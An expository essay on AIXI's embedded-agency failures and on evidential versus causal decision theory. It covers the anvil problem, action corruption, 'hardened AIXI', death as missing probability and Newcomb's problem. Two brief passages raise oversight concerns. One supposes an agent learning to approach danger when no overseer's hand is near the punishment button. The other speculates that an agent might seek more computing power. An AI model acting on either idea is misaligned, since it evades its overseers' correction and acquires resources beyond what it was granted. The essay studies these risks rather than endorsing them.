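Cole Wyeth, Hutter's co-author on the formal study of AIXI's embeddedness failures, objects to the comparison of lengths. In *Responses to ~all criticisms of AIXI* (2025), he points out that AIXI's hypotheses receive the actions as an extra input, so they don't have to explain them. He argues that A's record of what it chose is always a simpler explanation than physics, as long as the record matches the actions A sees itself perform. In a comment on Christiano's post, he adds that the argument mainly applies to agents that have to predict their own actions as data, and to cases where something can tamper with the actions.

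This is clearly right in some simple worlds. Another commenter imagines A connected to a repeater, which sends each output back as the next input. "Copy the last action" is a very short program, while a program that ignored the actions would have to compute A's complicated outputs some other way.

The reply is less convincing in the world Christiano describes. There, a program has to simulate physics to predict what arrives on W1. The simulation includes A's computer, so it produces A's outputs without any extra bits. Model 1 can read the actions from its input, but it needs 10,000 bits of instructions for where to put them in the simulation.

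The comparison can reverse if A models only the room around it. Model 2 can then no longer derive A's program and memory from the early universe and has to describe them separately, which could take up to 8 million bits if they fill a megabyte. Model 1 can leave the box empty and use 10,000 bits for the wire. Model 1 loses much of this advantage if A can look inside the box, because it then has to predict what A sees there.

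Practical approximations may avoid the issue. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) replaces the universal mixture with a smaller one that a computer can handle efficiently. The smaller mixture is unlikely to include a simulation of the agent's own hardware, so Model 2 is probably never a candidate. It would be a candidate for an agent that was good enough at physics.

### Do the odd models cancel?

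Wyeth also argues that even if Christiano were right about the lengths, an agent in full control of its actions would ignore the possibility that the environment computes its actions, because such hypotheses cancel out of the expected reward. This is true of Model 2, and Christiano makes the same point. Model 3 is harder to dismiss because A's output matters in one case there.

A commenter suggested that for every model like this that adds reward when A sends a certain string, another subtracts the same amount. The two should be equally complex, so their effects should cancel. Christiano had already called this kind of cancellation "outlandishly unlikely" in his post.

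Whether the two are equally complex depends on the universal computer. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, prove that on some universal computers, every computable environment is exactly as complex as the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. They construct one where every program starts with one of two keywords. One runs the rest of the program normally, and the other runs it with the sign of every reward reversed, both going in and coming out. On other computers the reversal may take extra bits, and a 20-bit difference gives the simpler environment about a million times the weight of the other.

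Even this special computer doesn't pair Model 3 with a twin that would cancel it. If A has been receiving a reward of 1 for its ordinary work, Model 3's reversed twin predicted −1, so the data have already ruled it out. Cancellation requires a model that agrees with Model 3 about every reward so far and reverses only the bonus for the string. Alexander and Hutter's theorem does not guarantee that this model is as simple as Model 3.

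Even with equal weights, the two models may not cancel, because A can learn. Suppose the string brings either 1 every time or −1 every time, with equal weight, and A has time to send it ten times. A can send it once and continue only if the result is good, for an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1) = 4.5, compared with 0 for never sending it. The two models cancel only if the effect happens once, or if A can't change its plan after seeing it.

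There is no general guarantee that the odd models will cancel and nothing else will, because the odd threat doesn't cancel under one of Leike and Hutter's two bad priors, and the real effects of A's actions do cancel under the other. The commenters may still be right about some more natural computer, but they don't prove it, and Christiano doesn't prove his view that the odd models would win.

### What the data leave open

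Christiano's prediction of erratic behavior therefore depends on how A approximates AIXI, what it can observe and which universal computer sets its starting weights. But whatever A does, if two models differ only about actions it never took, their relative weight depends only on those starting weights.

Another commenter described a further model of this kind. It takes a hypothetical output and works out what else would be true if A's program had produced it. To see how this differs from Models 1 and 2, suppose an identical computer in the next room receives the same inputs and controls a second lamp. A outputs 1, and both lamps light. The models disagree about what would have happened if A had output 0:

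| | A's lamp | Second lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | dark | lit |
| Model 2 | lit | lit |
| The commenter's model | dark | dark |

All three models fit what happened. AIXI favors whichever has the shortest program, and it isn't clear why a shorter program should be more accurate about an output that A never produced.

Engineers could refute Model 3 by sending the string themselves, which is the kind of correction Wyeth has in mind for AIXI's false beliefs about untried actions. But if physics is deterministic, they couldn't tell Model 1 from Model 2, because a simulation of the universe includes the engineers and predicts what they send.

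## The anvil and radiation examples: actions altered by the environment

Christiano expected an agent like AIXI to doubt that its actions have any effect. An older objection is almost the reverse, that AIXI can't doubt it will keep choosing well, whatever happens to the machine it runs on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this objection in a blog comment quoted in the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*. He predicted that AIXI and a computable version of it would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity, because neither can conceive of an outside event that changes how it computes.

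Part of this applies to any learner, since a toddler doesn't know what an anvil does either. Nobody has proved that AIXI would run the experiment, and its caution about the locked door suggests that it might not. AIXI is peculiar in how it treats its own future behavior. Its formula takes a maximum over actions at every later step, so AIXI assumes that next Tuesday it will take whatever action is best then. *Anvil Problem* points out that AIXI keeps this assumption even if something will predictably destroy its hardware before Tuesday.

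Bensinger (2014) presents the objection in *The Problem with AIXI* as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes a scanner that passes over AIXI's transistors and reports their states as percepts, so that AIXI can learn how its computations correspond to its circuits. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the scanner's output but would still assume that its future actions follow from its present memories. If a fault were about to wipe the memory chip, AIXI could predict what the scanner would show, but not that it would then act like an agent with no memories.

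Xia also suggests that the programmers could train AIXI by lowering its reward a little each time it lifts the anvil or goes near a cliff, and that AIXI would generalize. Bensinger answers that it would learn what the programmers punish, which may not include dangers they haven't thought of. Small punishments at the edge of a cliff don't rule out a large reward at the bottom. And if AIXI notices that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, it has a reason to approach the edge when nobody is there.

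### The Heating Up game

Soares (2015) tries to make the difficulty precise with a game in the MIRI technical report *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but the agent must first reverse a hash, a scrambled code that takes enormous computation to undo. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. An agent that stays cool therefore gets 1 for P or 10 for X, and an overheated agent gets 0 for either.

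Suppose two agents both output P, one immediately and the other after an hour of work on the hash. An environment in Hutter's sense receives only their actions, so ν(e || a) must be the same for both, but the box treats them differently. Soares concludes that no environment in Hutter's class captures the game. Scoring an agent would require locating it inside its world and deciding what it "could have done" on its particular hardware.

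Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, calls this a poor example. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it can learn their effects, including heat. If it doesn't control them, the game is somewhat unfair to it, and it could still learn from similar situations that it is about to heat up. A reader of Soares's forum post of the same title (2015) had already suggested something similar, in which sensors report the computer's heat as part of its observations.

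This seems right about AIXI's ability to learn. "Start the long search" can count as an action, and the heat is then an ordinary consequence of that action. Soares's question about scoring is harder to resolve, because the answer now depends on where we draw the line between the agent and its computer.

### The robot in the radioactive room

In Wyeth's improved version, the heat disrupts the hardware, so the agent makes decisions it didn't intend. He credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler case, a robot that cleans up after a nuclear disaster. In some rooms, the radiation is strong enough to flip bits in the robot's circuits and make it misbehave. Wyeth argues that AIXI would never learn to stay out of these rooms and would keep going back in, planning each time to "just behave properly".

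Suppose cleaning the radioactive room earns a reward of 1 per step, smashing the equipment there earns 0, and sweeping the corridor outside earns 0.5. Inside the room, radiation turns four out of five "clean" commands into "smash". The robot would average 0.2 per step in the room, so it should stay in the corridor.

Suppose AIXI has spent 1,000 steps in the room, and its history records the actions actually performed. The history contains about 800 smashes, each followed by a reward of 0, and about 200 cleans, each followed by a reward of 1. From these, AIXI correctly predicts that smashing earns 0 and cleaning earns 1. It values the room by the best action available there, which is cleaning, so it expects a reward of 1 per step and goes back in.

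AIXI's action counterfactuals are correct here, since it would get 1 if it cleaned. It is wrong about which action will occur, and the mixture ξ^AI assigns no probabilities to actions. More experience doesn't help, because a hypothesis gains or loses weight only through its predictions of percepts. After eight hundred unplanned smashes, AIXI has learned a good deal about smashing but still hasn't learned how likely it is to smash.

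Action corruption occurs when the environment changes an action between the agent's choice and its effect. The anvil is an extreme case, in which none of the agent's choices ever has its normal effect again.

### Replies from AIXI's defenders

Hutter has always maintained that AIXI would leave the anvil alone. He argues that people believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly got along fine. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who had discussed this with Hutter adds that AIXI would form a model of itself by watching its own actions through its camera, much as people see their own hands when they write.

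That answer works well for bodies, because AIXI can learn that a robot with a crushed arm can't lift anything. Another commenter imagines one AIXI running on machines in several places that share data. Each time somebody destroys a machine, AIXI can no longer observe or act in that place, and it could predict the same loss for the last machine.

That answer is weaker when it comes to choices. People who believed in souls still expected drink and fever to affect their decisions, and some of them locked the bottle away beforehand. The robot would have to take similar precautions to stay out of the radioactive room. Human dualists evidently believed the body could interfere with the soul's decisions, but in AIXI's formula the world can influence AIXI's choices only through percepts.

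Bensinger also posted replies from three anonymous AIXI specialists. One thought that AIXI would observe enough of its body to speculate about modifying itself, even though it can't model itself perfectly, and that people can't fully understand themselves either. Another compared AIXI's designers to parents, who can punish a child for going near something dangerous before the child knows what the danger is. This specialist added that AIXI explores only as much as is rational, so it might be easier to manage than a teenager. Variants of AIXI that explore more would be harder to control.

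The same specialist said death needs no special treatment, because to an agent that maximizes reward, the end of all percepts is no different from a screen that stays black forever and a reward that never changes.

### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a version of this claim. A semimeasure's probabilities can fall short of 1 when programs stall, and Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall for the next percept as the probability that the agent dies. After history h and action a_t, it is

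L_ν(h a_t) = 1 − Σ_{e_t} ν(e_t | h a_t).

If no percept arrives, the agent has no new history to respond to, so it never acts again. Now replace the missing probability with an extra percept, "dead", which repeats forever and always comes with a reward of 0. Martin and colleagues show that every policy has exactly the same value as before. AIXI can therefore avoid death without any explicit concept of it. (They use a definition of value that keeps the reward earned before death. The formula given earlier, with a final step m, counts only histories that last until m, so dying early also cancels what came before.)

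Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here it can, because the hidden zero reward for death stays the same. Suppose an agent that knows its environment can either stay on a cliff, earning 0.3 per step, or jump and die. It stays, because 0.3 is more than 0. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying earns −0.7 per step and death still earns 0, so it jumps.

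An agent that has to learn its environment faces another problem, because it can't observe its own death. Suppose it gives equal weight to a risky world, where every step kills it with probability 0.1, and a safe world that is otherwise identical. It survives 20 steps with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12, in the risky world and 1 in the safe one. If it is still alive after 20 steps, it gives the risky world a weight of only 11%, and after 50 steps about 0.5%. But if the world is risky, the next step is as dangerous as the first. Martin and colleagues prove that in such worlds AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it actually follows goes to zero with probability 1, where the probability counts only histories it survives.

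The result doesn't extend to actions AIXI never takes. As with the locked door, an agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence about the jump, so if it initially expected jumping to be harmful, it continues to expect that.

Bensinger doubts that the fear would arise. His character Xia suggests adding programs that halt. Bensinger answers that a program that reproduces the agent's experience and then halts will always be more complex than some program that reproduces it and keeps running. One of the specialists estimated AIXI's initial probability of dying at step t at about 2^−K(t), where K(t) is the length of the shortest description of t. For a step that takes 30 bits to describe, that is about one in a billion. The specialist thought that suitable experience might push the probability close to 1, and called for a formal proof or disproof.

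AIXI can represent the end of its percepts as missing probability, so the claim that it can't represent death at all is too strong. But the probability is missing because the environment's program stops, and AIXI can't distinguish a world that ends from one that goes on without it, though this makes no difference to its reward. The radioactive room is a more serious problem. The robot survives and keeps receiving percepts, so no probability is missing, but it still outputs the wrong actions.

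### Two versions of AIXI after an altered action

Suppose that after step 718 a change to AIXI's chip gives action a_1 the effect of a_2. AIXI chooses to stretch out its left arm and sees the right one move. One of the specialists replied that an environment that swaps the two actions is just another computable environment, which AIXI can learn like any other.

This works only if AIXI's history contains the action it chose. In the radioactive room, the history instead contained the action that came out. AIXI's definition doesn't specify which action the history should contain. It defines AIXI as the policy with the highest expected reward, which determines what AIXI does after every history that the policy can produce, but an altered action leads to a history that the policy can't produce. Hutter and Wyeth disagreed about the anvil for some time before discovering that they had different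 extensions of the definition in mind.

The simpler extension treats the recorded actions as AIXI's own and computes the best next action given that record. AIXI then behaves as if it had been watching a clumsy friend play a video game and had just been handed the controller. It can learn about the game from the friend's blunders, but it has no reason to expect that it will blunder in the same way.

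The other extension ignores the recorded actions and works out what AIXI would have done. Let π be AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for ties. Given the percepts e, the recomputed actions are

a*(e)_t = π(a*(e)_1 e_1 … a*(e)_{t−1} e_{t−1}).

AIXI recomputes its first action, which requires no data, then uses that action and the first percept to recompute the second, and so on up to the present. By step t, this takes roughly t times as much computation as computing only the current action. If a recomputed action doesn't match what AIXI sees itself do, AIXI attributes the difference to the environment. Wyeth, who developed this version with Hutter, calls it "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation.

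To state what it achieves, let f(a′_i | h′_i, a_i) be the probability that the action a_i comes out as a′_i, where h′_i contains the earlier percepts and the earlier actions as they came out. If the outside world is μ, one can move the corruption into the environment by defining

μ_f(e_1…e_t || a_1…a_t) = Σ_{a′_1…a′_t} μ(e_1…e_t || a′_1…a′_t) Π_i f(a′_i | h′_i, a_i).

μ_f takes the agent's chosen actions as input. It sums over all the actions these might be changed into, and μ responds to the changed actions. If μ and f are computable, μ_f is an ordinary member of AIXI's class of environments.

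The equivalence theorem is that hardened AIXI, acting in μ while f corrupts its actions, receives any given percepts e_1…e_t with the same probability as ordinary AIXI acting in μ_f with no corruption. The proof uses the fact that, given those percepts, hardened AIXI chooses a*(e)_i at each step i, whatever actions f produced earlier. Summing over the actions f could produce then gives the percepts' probability as μ_f(e_1…e_t || a*(e)_1…a*(e)_t), by the definition of μ_f. Ordinary AIXI makes the same choices in μ_f, because nothing there alters its record, so it receives the percepts with the same probability.

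So the two agents also have the same expected reward. Hardened AIXI deals with corruption exactly as well as AIXI deals with any other environment, and it is just as vulnerable to traps and bad priors.

### One flipped action

The cleaning robot from the earlier example has two steps left. The rewards are still 1 for cleaning, 0 for smashing and 0.5 for a step in the corridor, and the robot can see what its arm does. It has two hypotheses. Under the first, with weight 0.6, the radiation is harmless. Under the second, which has weight 0.4 and is true, the radiation turns every "clean" into "smash" and does not affect other actions.

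Both versions begin by choosing to clean. If the radiation is harmless, the robot can clean twice and earn 2. If it isn't, the robot expects to find out, retreat to the corridor and earn 0.5. The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.4, compared with 1.1 for spending the first step in the corridor and then trying to clean. The radiation then flips the action, so the arm smashes a cabinet and the reward is 0.

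| | Accepts the recorded action | Recomputes the action |
|---|---|---|
| First action in its history | smash | clean |
| Weight on "harmless" afterwards | 0.6 | 0 |
| Expected reward for cleaning next | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second choice | clean | corridor |
| Reward at the second step | 0 | 0.5 |

A robot that treats the smash as its own action learns nothing about the radiation, since both hypotheses predict a broken cabinet after "smash". Its weights on them would stay the same even after a thousand such flips. The hardened robot uses the probability of a broken cabinet after "clean", which is 0 if the radiation is harmless and 1 if it isn't, so one observation is enough to tell which hypothesis is true. Ordinary AIXI in μ_f would also choose to clean, see the smash and leave, as the theorem requires.

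The recomputed actions also bear on Christiano's problem, in which a robot that learns how physics drives its arm might conclude that physics explains everything and its choices have no effect. If physics predicts the robot's choices only imperfectly, while a*(e) matches them whenever the hardware works properly, the hypothesis that the choices control the arm gains weight. During a malfunction, a*(e) stops matching, and the purely physical hypothesis predicts better. Hardened AIXI would then regard itself as in control roughly when it is. This depends on physics being a worse predictor than the recomputation, the same condition that decided between Christiano's Models 1 and 2.

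### What hardened AIXI still can't do

Hardened AIXI discards the record of which actions came out, so it needs another way to learn this. In the example, the missing reward would have been enough. If the supervisor rewarded the robot only at the end of a long shift, the robot would have to see its arm. A camera or a sensor on the output wire can solve this by adding an image of each action to the percepts. The theorem holds without such an image, but it then guarantees only that hardened AIXI does as well as AIXI would in a world where the environment's effects on the actions are hidden.

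The anvil argument also requires AIXI to have experienced some harmless tampering first. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes sticking a magnet to a fuse so that AIXI can see its right arm slow down. Bensinger objected that AIXI would still not understand its choices as physical. Hardened AIXI does not need that understanding. After enough magnets, the simplest account of when its actions go wrong will involve the physics of the circuits in its box, and the same physics implies that an anvil would make them go wrong permanently. It would then avoid the anvil because it expects no control and perhaps no reward afterwards. Without any such experience, it may not learn this just from observing that computers exist, and its attitude to the anvil then depends on its starting weights.

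Two of Bensinger's other points still apply. Programmers can stage only the kinds of damage they have thought of, though AIXI should be good at generalizing from them. Some damage also destroys the evidence that it happened. The actions are recomputed from stored percepts, so if radiation flips a bit in the robot's memory of what it saw, a*(e) may include choices AIXI never made.

A real machine could only approximate AIXI's choices. If it were given a faster processor, it might recompute its past choices, find better actions than the ones it took, and classify its old mistakes as corruption. It might then conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, and seek more for that reason. Nobody has proved that this would happen.

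Hardened AIXI's most fundamental limit is that a*(e) stands for what an undamaged AIXI would choose. The agent can represent any computable interference between that choice and its effect, but not a change in the choice itself. It assumes that it will make the best choice at every later step, even if something then alters the result. It could therefore learn that a new motor would make its arm stronger, but it can't represent a new processor that would make its decisions better. Wyeth has since turned to an agent that plans one step at a time and doesn't assume that it will control its later actions.

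## Newcomb's problem and the parasite problem: three ways to predict from an action

Hardened AIXI can learn that the world interferes with its actions, but it assumes that nothing in the world shapes the choice behind them. Without that assumption, a choice can carry information about the agent's surroundings. Everitt and colleagues study agents in this position. In their model, a hidden state s, such as an infection or the contents of a closed box, influences both the agent's action a and the percept e that follows. The action influences the percept too. The probability of all three together is

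P(s, a, e) = P(s) P(a | s) P(e | s, a).

AIXI's hypotheses have no counterpart to the middle factor, because they already specify what follows each action. Here the agent has to work that out for itself, and it can do so by conditioning or by intervening, as in the cat-picture example:

- Conditioning: P(e | a) = Σ_s P(e | s, a) P(s | a)
- Intervening: P(e | do(a)) = Σ_s P(e | s, a) P(s)

Evidential and causal decision theory both pick the action with the highest expected reward, but evidential decision theory calculates that reward by conditioning on the action, and causal decision theory calculates it by intervening. They use the same predictions of what each action would lead to in each hidden state, and differ only in how likely they take the hidden states to be when the agent considers the action.

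### The kitten

Suppose a parasite makes its hosts ill and fond of cats. An agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Half of all agents have the parasite. Infected agents pet the kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Illness lowers the agent's utility by 10, and petting the kitten raises it by 1.

| | Reward if infected | Reward if healthy | Expected reward, conditioning | Expected reward, intervening |
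|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | −9 | 1 | −7 | −4 |
| Don't pet | −10 | 0 | −2 | −5 |

By Bayes' rule, 80% of the agents that pet the kitten have the parasite, so conditioning on petting gives an expected value of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7. Intervening leaves the probability of infection at one half, so the expected value of petting is 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4. The evidential agent therefore leaves the kitten alone, and the causal agent pets it.

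Petting the kitten is better by exactly 1 whether or not the agent is infected. The evidential agent gives up this benefit because petting would raise the probability it assigns to being infected from 0.2 to 0.8, even though refusing to pet the kitten doesn't change whether it is infected.

Everitt and colleagues take the parasite problem from an early version of Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023). Philosophers used to describe the same problem using a lesion that causes both smoking and cancer, which is confusing because smoking does cause cancer. The parasite is real, but according to a LessWrong page on the *toxoplasmosis dilemma*, the studies linking it to a love of cats in humans may have failed to replicate.

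The causal answer also depends on how the modeller describes the environment. Suppose the model leaves out the parasite and includes only how often agents pet kittens and how often each group falls ill. The observable probabilities stay the same, so conditioning still gives −7 and −2. Intervening now gives −7 and −2 as well, because the model has no hidden state whose probability could stay unchanged, and the causal agent refuses to pet the kitten. Everitt and colleagues say it is still an open question which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

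### The two boxes

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the most famous problem of this type in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a reliable predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to one-box and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing.

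Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the opaque box is full half the time. If we condition on the action, the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 for two-boxing. If we intervene on the action, the expected payoffs are $500,000 and $501,000. Under causal decision theory, two-boxing is better however likely the opaque box is to be full, because the second box always adds $1,000.

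With these prizes, conditioning favors one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues argue that similar situations are common, since employers try to predict whether an employee will be trustworthy and parents try to predict what their children will do. Someone predicting an AI might even have its source code.

Philosophers disagree about the answer. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favored two-boxing and 21.3% favored one-boxing.

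### The case for each theory

The causal theorist points out that the million is already either in the box or not when the agent chooses. A friend who could see inside would advise taking both boxes in either case. The agent knows this without asking, so taking only one box seems strange.

This argument needs some care, because similar reasoning can go badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if they are going to pass, and also wasted effort if they are going to fail. The mistake is that studying affects whether the student passes. Two-boxing doesn't affect a prediction that somebody has already made, so causal theorists think their own argument is sound. (Not all two-boxers rely on it. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the general principle behind it and defend two-boxing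 on other grounds.)

Evidential theorists reply that one-boxers end up with about a million dollars and two-boxers with about a thousand, and that everybody knows this beforehand. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), the philosopher David Lewis defended two-boxing and answered that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". In his view, two-boxers never had a chance at the million, because it wasn't in the box when they chose.

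This answer would be more convincing if a predictor could also make evidential agents poor. Lewis imagined a predictor who announces that it will leave the million for whichever choice is irrational under evidential theory. If that choice were one-boxing, then one-boxing would be strong evidence of a million, which would make it rational under the theory. The same contradiction arises for two-boxing, so no such predictor is possible. Lewis still thought two-boxing was right, but he conceded that the argument about riches ends in a standoff.

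The impossibility follows from the definition of evidential theory, which always recommends the choice associated with the best expected outcome. It won't persuade someone who thinks an agent should care about what its choice causes. Still, a causal agent can foresee that agents who choose as it does will be poorer, which is uncomfortable for a theory of good decisions.

Everitt and colleagues propose judging the theories by whether they get the most reward. They count one-boxing and petting the kitten as the winning choices, so each theory fails one of the problems. Altair also concludes that both theories fail systematically.

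In the parasite problem, which action wins depends on how we compare agents. Agents that leave the kitten alone do better on average than agents that pet it, just as one-boxers do better than two-boxers. Petting wins only if we instead compare how agents would do if we installed the same decision rule in all of them. Half would be infected under either rule, so causal agents would average −4 and evidential agents −5. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would respond to the installed rule, so evidential agents would average $990,000 and causal agents $11,000. The decision rule affects the prediction but not the infection. Conditioning, which uses P(s | a), and intervening, which uses P(s), both ignore this difference and treat the two problems alike.

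Some evidential theorists deny that their theory gives the wrong answer about the kitten. The parasite presumably works by making its host want to pet cats. An agent that notices this desire already has evidence that it is infected, and acting on the desire adds none, so the theory lets it pet the kitten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the tickle defense and credits it to Ellery Eells, who thought it would also make evidential agents two-box, because an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already knows whatever the predictor based its prediction on. The defense fails for agents that don't know themselves this well, or when the predictor knows something about their decision-making that they don't.

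Causal theory also has trouble when an agent's choice is evidence that another choice would be better. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper used in 1978, a man can spend midnight in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, who predicts people well, will wait in the city where he expects the man to be. Once the man decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think Death will be there and that he should stay in Damascus. If he then decides to stay, he has the same reason to leave. He can escape the loop by tossing a coin if Death can't predict the toss.

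### Plans with several steps

An agent that acts more than once also has to decide whether its future actions count as evidence. Everitt and colleagues define three rules. Let h be the history so far, a_t the next action and μ the agent's model. Each rule predicts the next percept by averaging μ(e_t | s, …) over the hidden states, but they use different weights:

| Rule | Weight on hidden state s |
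|---|---|
| Action-evidential | μ(s \| h, a_t) |
| Policy-evidential | μ(s \| h, a_t and the plan for every later step) |
| Causal | μ(s \| h) |

The agent adds the reward for the next percept to the value of continuing from there, and works backwards from the last step. It considers only plans that it would still want to follow when the time came. (Wyeth and Hutter point out that a version of AIXI with one distribution over actions and percepts uses a kind of action-evidential rule, and Meulemans and colleagues build agents for games against copies of themselves on it.)

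Under all three rules, past actions are evidence. A causal agent pets the kitten because it puts the probability of infection at 0.5. As soon as it has petted the kitten, it raises that probability to 0.8. AIXI never updates on its own actions in this way.

Intervening on every action from now to the end gives the same prediction for e_t as intervening on the next action alone, so there is no separate policy-causal rule. The intervention removes the factors for the probability of those actions in each hidden state s. For a given s, only the probabilities of the percepts remain, and those for percepts after e_t sum to 1. This leaves μ(e_t | s, h a_t), weighted by μ(s | h), which is also the result of intervening on a_t alone. Conditioning keeps the factors for later actions, and they can change the weights on s.

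To distinguish the two evidential rules, Everitt and colleagues let the agent see a doctor before it meets any kitten. Seeing the doctor cures the parasite but lowers the agent's utility by 4. An agent that stays home will certainly meet a kitten if it is healthy, but only with probability 0.2 if it is infected. Both evidential agents would refuse to pet the kitten.

The action-evidential agent expects to fall ill without meeting a kitten with probability 2/5. With probability 3/5 it meets one, and after refusing to pet it, the agent would put the probability of infection at only 1/21. Staying home is therefore worth

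2/5 × (−10) + 3/5 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3,

which is worse than −4, so it sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent conditions from the start on its plan not to pet. This lowers the probability of falling ill without meeting a kitten to 10/31, and staying home is worth about −3.5, so it skips the doctor. The causal agent sees the doctor, because staying home and petting any kitten it meets would be worth −4.4.

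The policy-evidential result depends on a meaningless action in the model. An infected agent that meets no kitten has nothing left to decide, but the model still gives it a second action, with probability 1/2 for each option, and the plan has to specify one. This halves the weight of the histories in which the agent is infected and meets no kitten. Without the extra action, the probability of infection given the plan is 0.21/0.41, or about 51%. Staying home is then worth −5.1, so the policy-evidential agent sees the doctor as well.

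The formal rule doesn't support the informal explanation for skipping the doctor, which is that the agent treats being the kind of agent that wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy. The rule conditions on histories consistent with the plan, and a history in which an infected agent never meets a kitten is consistent with any plan about kittens. The intended result requires conditioning on what the agent is disposed to do. If 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy ones are disposed to refuse to pet a kitten, this disposition lowers the probability of infection to 20%, and staying home is worth −2.

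**Looking into the box.** Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem can look into the opaque box before it chooses. Once it has seen the contents, its choice gives no further evidence about them, so all three kinds of agent would take both boxes.

The action-evidential agent assigns a value of $501,000 to looking and then two-boxing, and $990,000 to one-boxing without looking. It would pay up to $489,000 to keep the box shut. The policy-evidential agent would also refuse to look. Its rule also assigns $990,000 to a plan to look and then one-box regardless, but the agent wouldn't stick to this plan after seeing the money. The causal agent expects $501,000 either way, so it is indifferent to looking.

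Paying to avoid a free look seems irrational, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2024 result by Nielsen that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. But the agent that refuses to look usually gets a million dollars.

**Signing a contract.** Suppose the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. If it signs before the predictor makes its prediction, the predictor will expect it to one-box, and the fine makes one-boxing $1,000 better than two-boxing. The causal agent signs and ends up with $700,000. The evidential agents don't need the contract, because they would one-box anyway, and they expect $990,000.

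So the causal agent pays $300,000 to stop itself from following its own theory later. If somebody offers the contract after the prediction, the agent refuses, because signing can no longer affect what is in the box. Causal theorists can accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may be rational beforehand to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even if one-boxing itself is irrational.

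In these calculations, the causal agent values refusing the contract at $501,000 because it thinks the box is full with probability 1/2. But the model gives the agent less self-knowledge than it could easily have. If the agent knew that it would two-box, and knew how accurate the predictor was, it would think the box was almost certainly empty and expect only $11,000.

### How much can an agent know about its own choice?

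Everitt and colleagues require the agent to be uncertain about its own actions. To avoid dividing by zero, they assume that the agent's model gives every action a positive probability in every hidden state, after any history that the state allows. The causal rule needs this assumption too, because it conditions on past actions and could otherwise divide by zero a step later. The assumption also rules out a perfect predictor, because two-boxing would then have zero probability whenever the box is full.

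The agents in the model follow deterministic policies, so in fact they take one particular action after each history. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between model and reality and justify it partly because the environment contains the agent and could modify its algorithm, so the agent might not do what it planned.

Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, gives a similar reason. Even if an agent has inspected its own decision-making system, the system could change slightly before it runs. Lewis argued that someone who is certain what they will do is no longer deliberating. The philosopher Isaac Levi went further, arguing that agents shouldn't assign any probabilities to their own actions while deliberating. James Joyce replied that they may, but that causal theory doesn't need them to.

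A tiny positive probability makes conditioning possible, but it doesn't make the answer reliable. Suppose the agent has learned that it almost never pets kittens, whether or not it is infected. Not petting is then hardly evidence of anything and is worth about −5. The value of petting depends on a ratio between two tiny probabilities:

| Probability of petting if infected | Probability of petting if healthy | P(infected \| pet) | Value of petting |
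|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.8 | −7 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.5 | −4 |
| 1 in a million | 4 in a million | 0.2 | −1 |

The agent should refuse in the first case and pet the kitten in the other two. But it would need millions of encounters to learn which case it is in, and it hardly ever takes the action that would let it find out. AIXI was in a similar position with the locked door, where its prediction about leaving depended entirely on its starting weights.

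Self-knowledge also changes how much evidence a choice provides. Hoang considers a predictor that has the same starting beliefs as the agent and all of the agent's data, plus some extra data. The predictor calculates a probability ω that the agent will one-box and fills the opaque box with that probability. Let p be the agent's own probability that it will one-box, and let σ² be the variance of ω, given what the agent knows. Then

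P(full | one-box) = p + σ²/p

P(full | two-box) = p − σ²/(1 − p).

The difference between these is σ²/(p(1 − p)). Conditioning favors one-boxing when this difference is at least r/R, where r is the visible prize and R is the hidden one. With the usual prizes and p = 0.5, a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points in the predictor's probability is enough.

If the predictor has no extra data, σ² is zero and conditioning leads to two-boxing. An evidential agent one-boxes only because the predictor knows something about the agent that the agent doesn't. This fits the tickle defense, and it means the evidential answer can change as the agent learns more about its own decision-making, even if the boxes and the predictor stay the same.

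### Rewards that depend on what the agent expects to do

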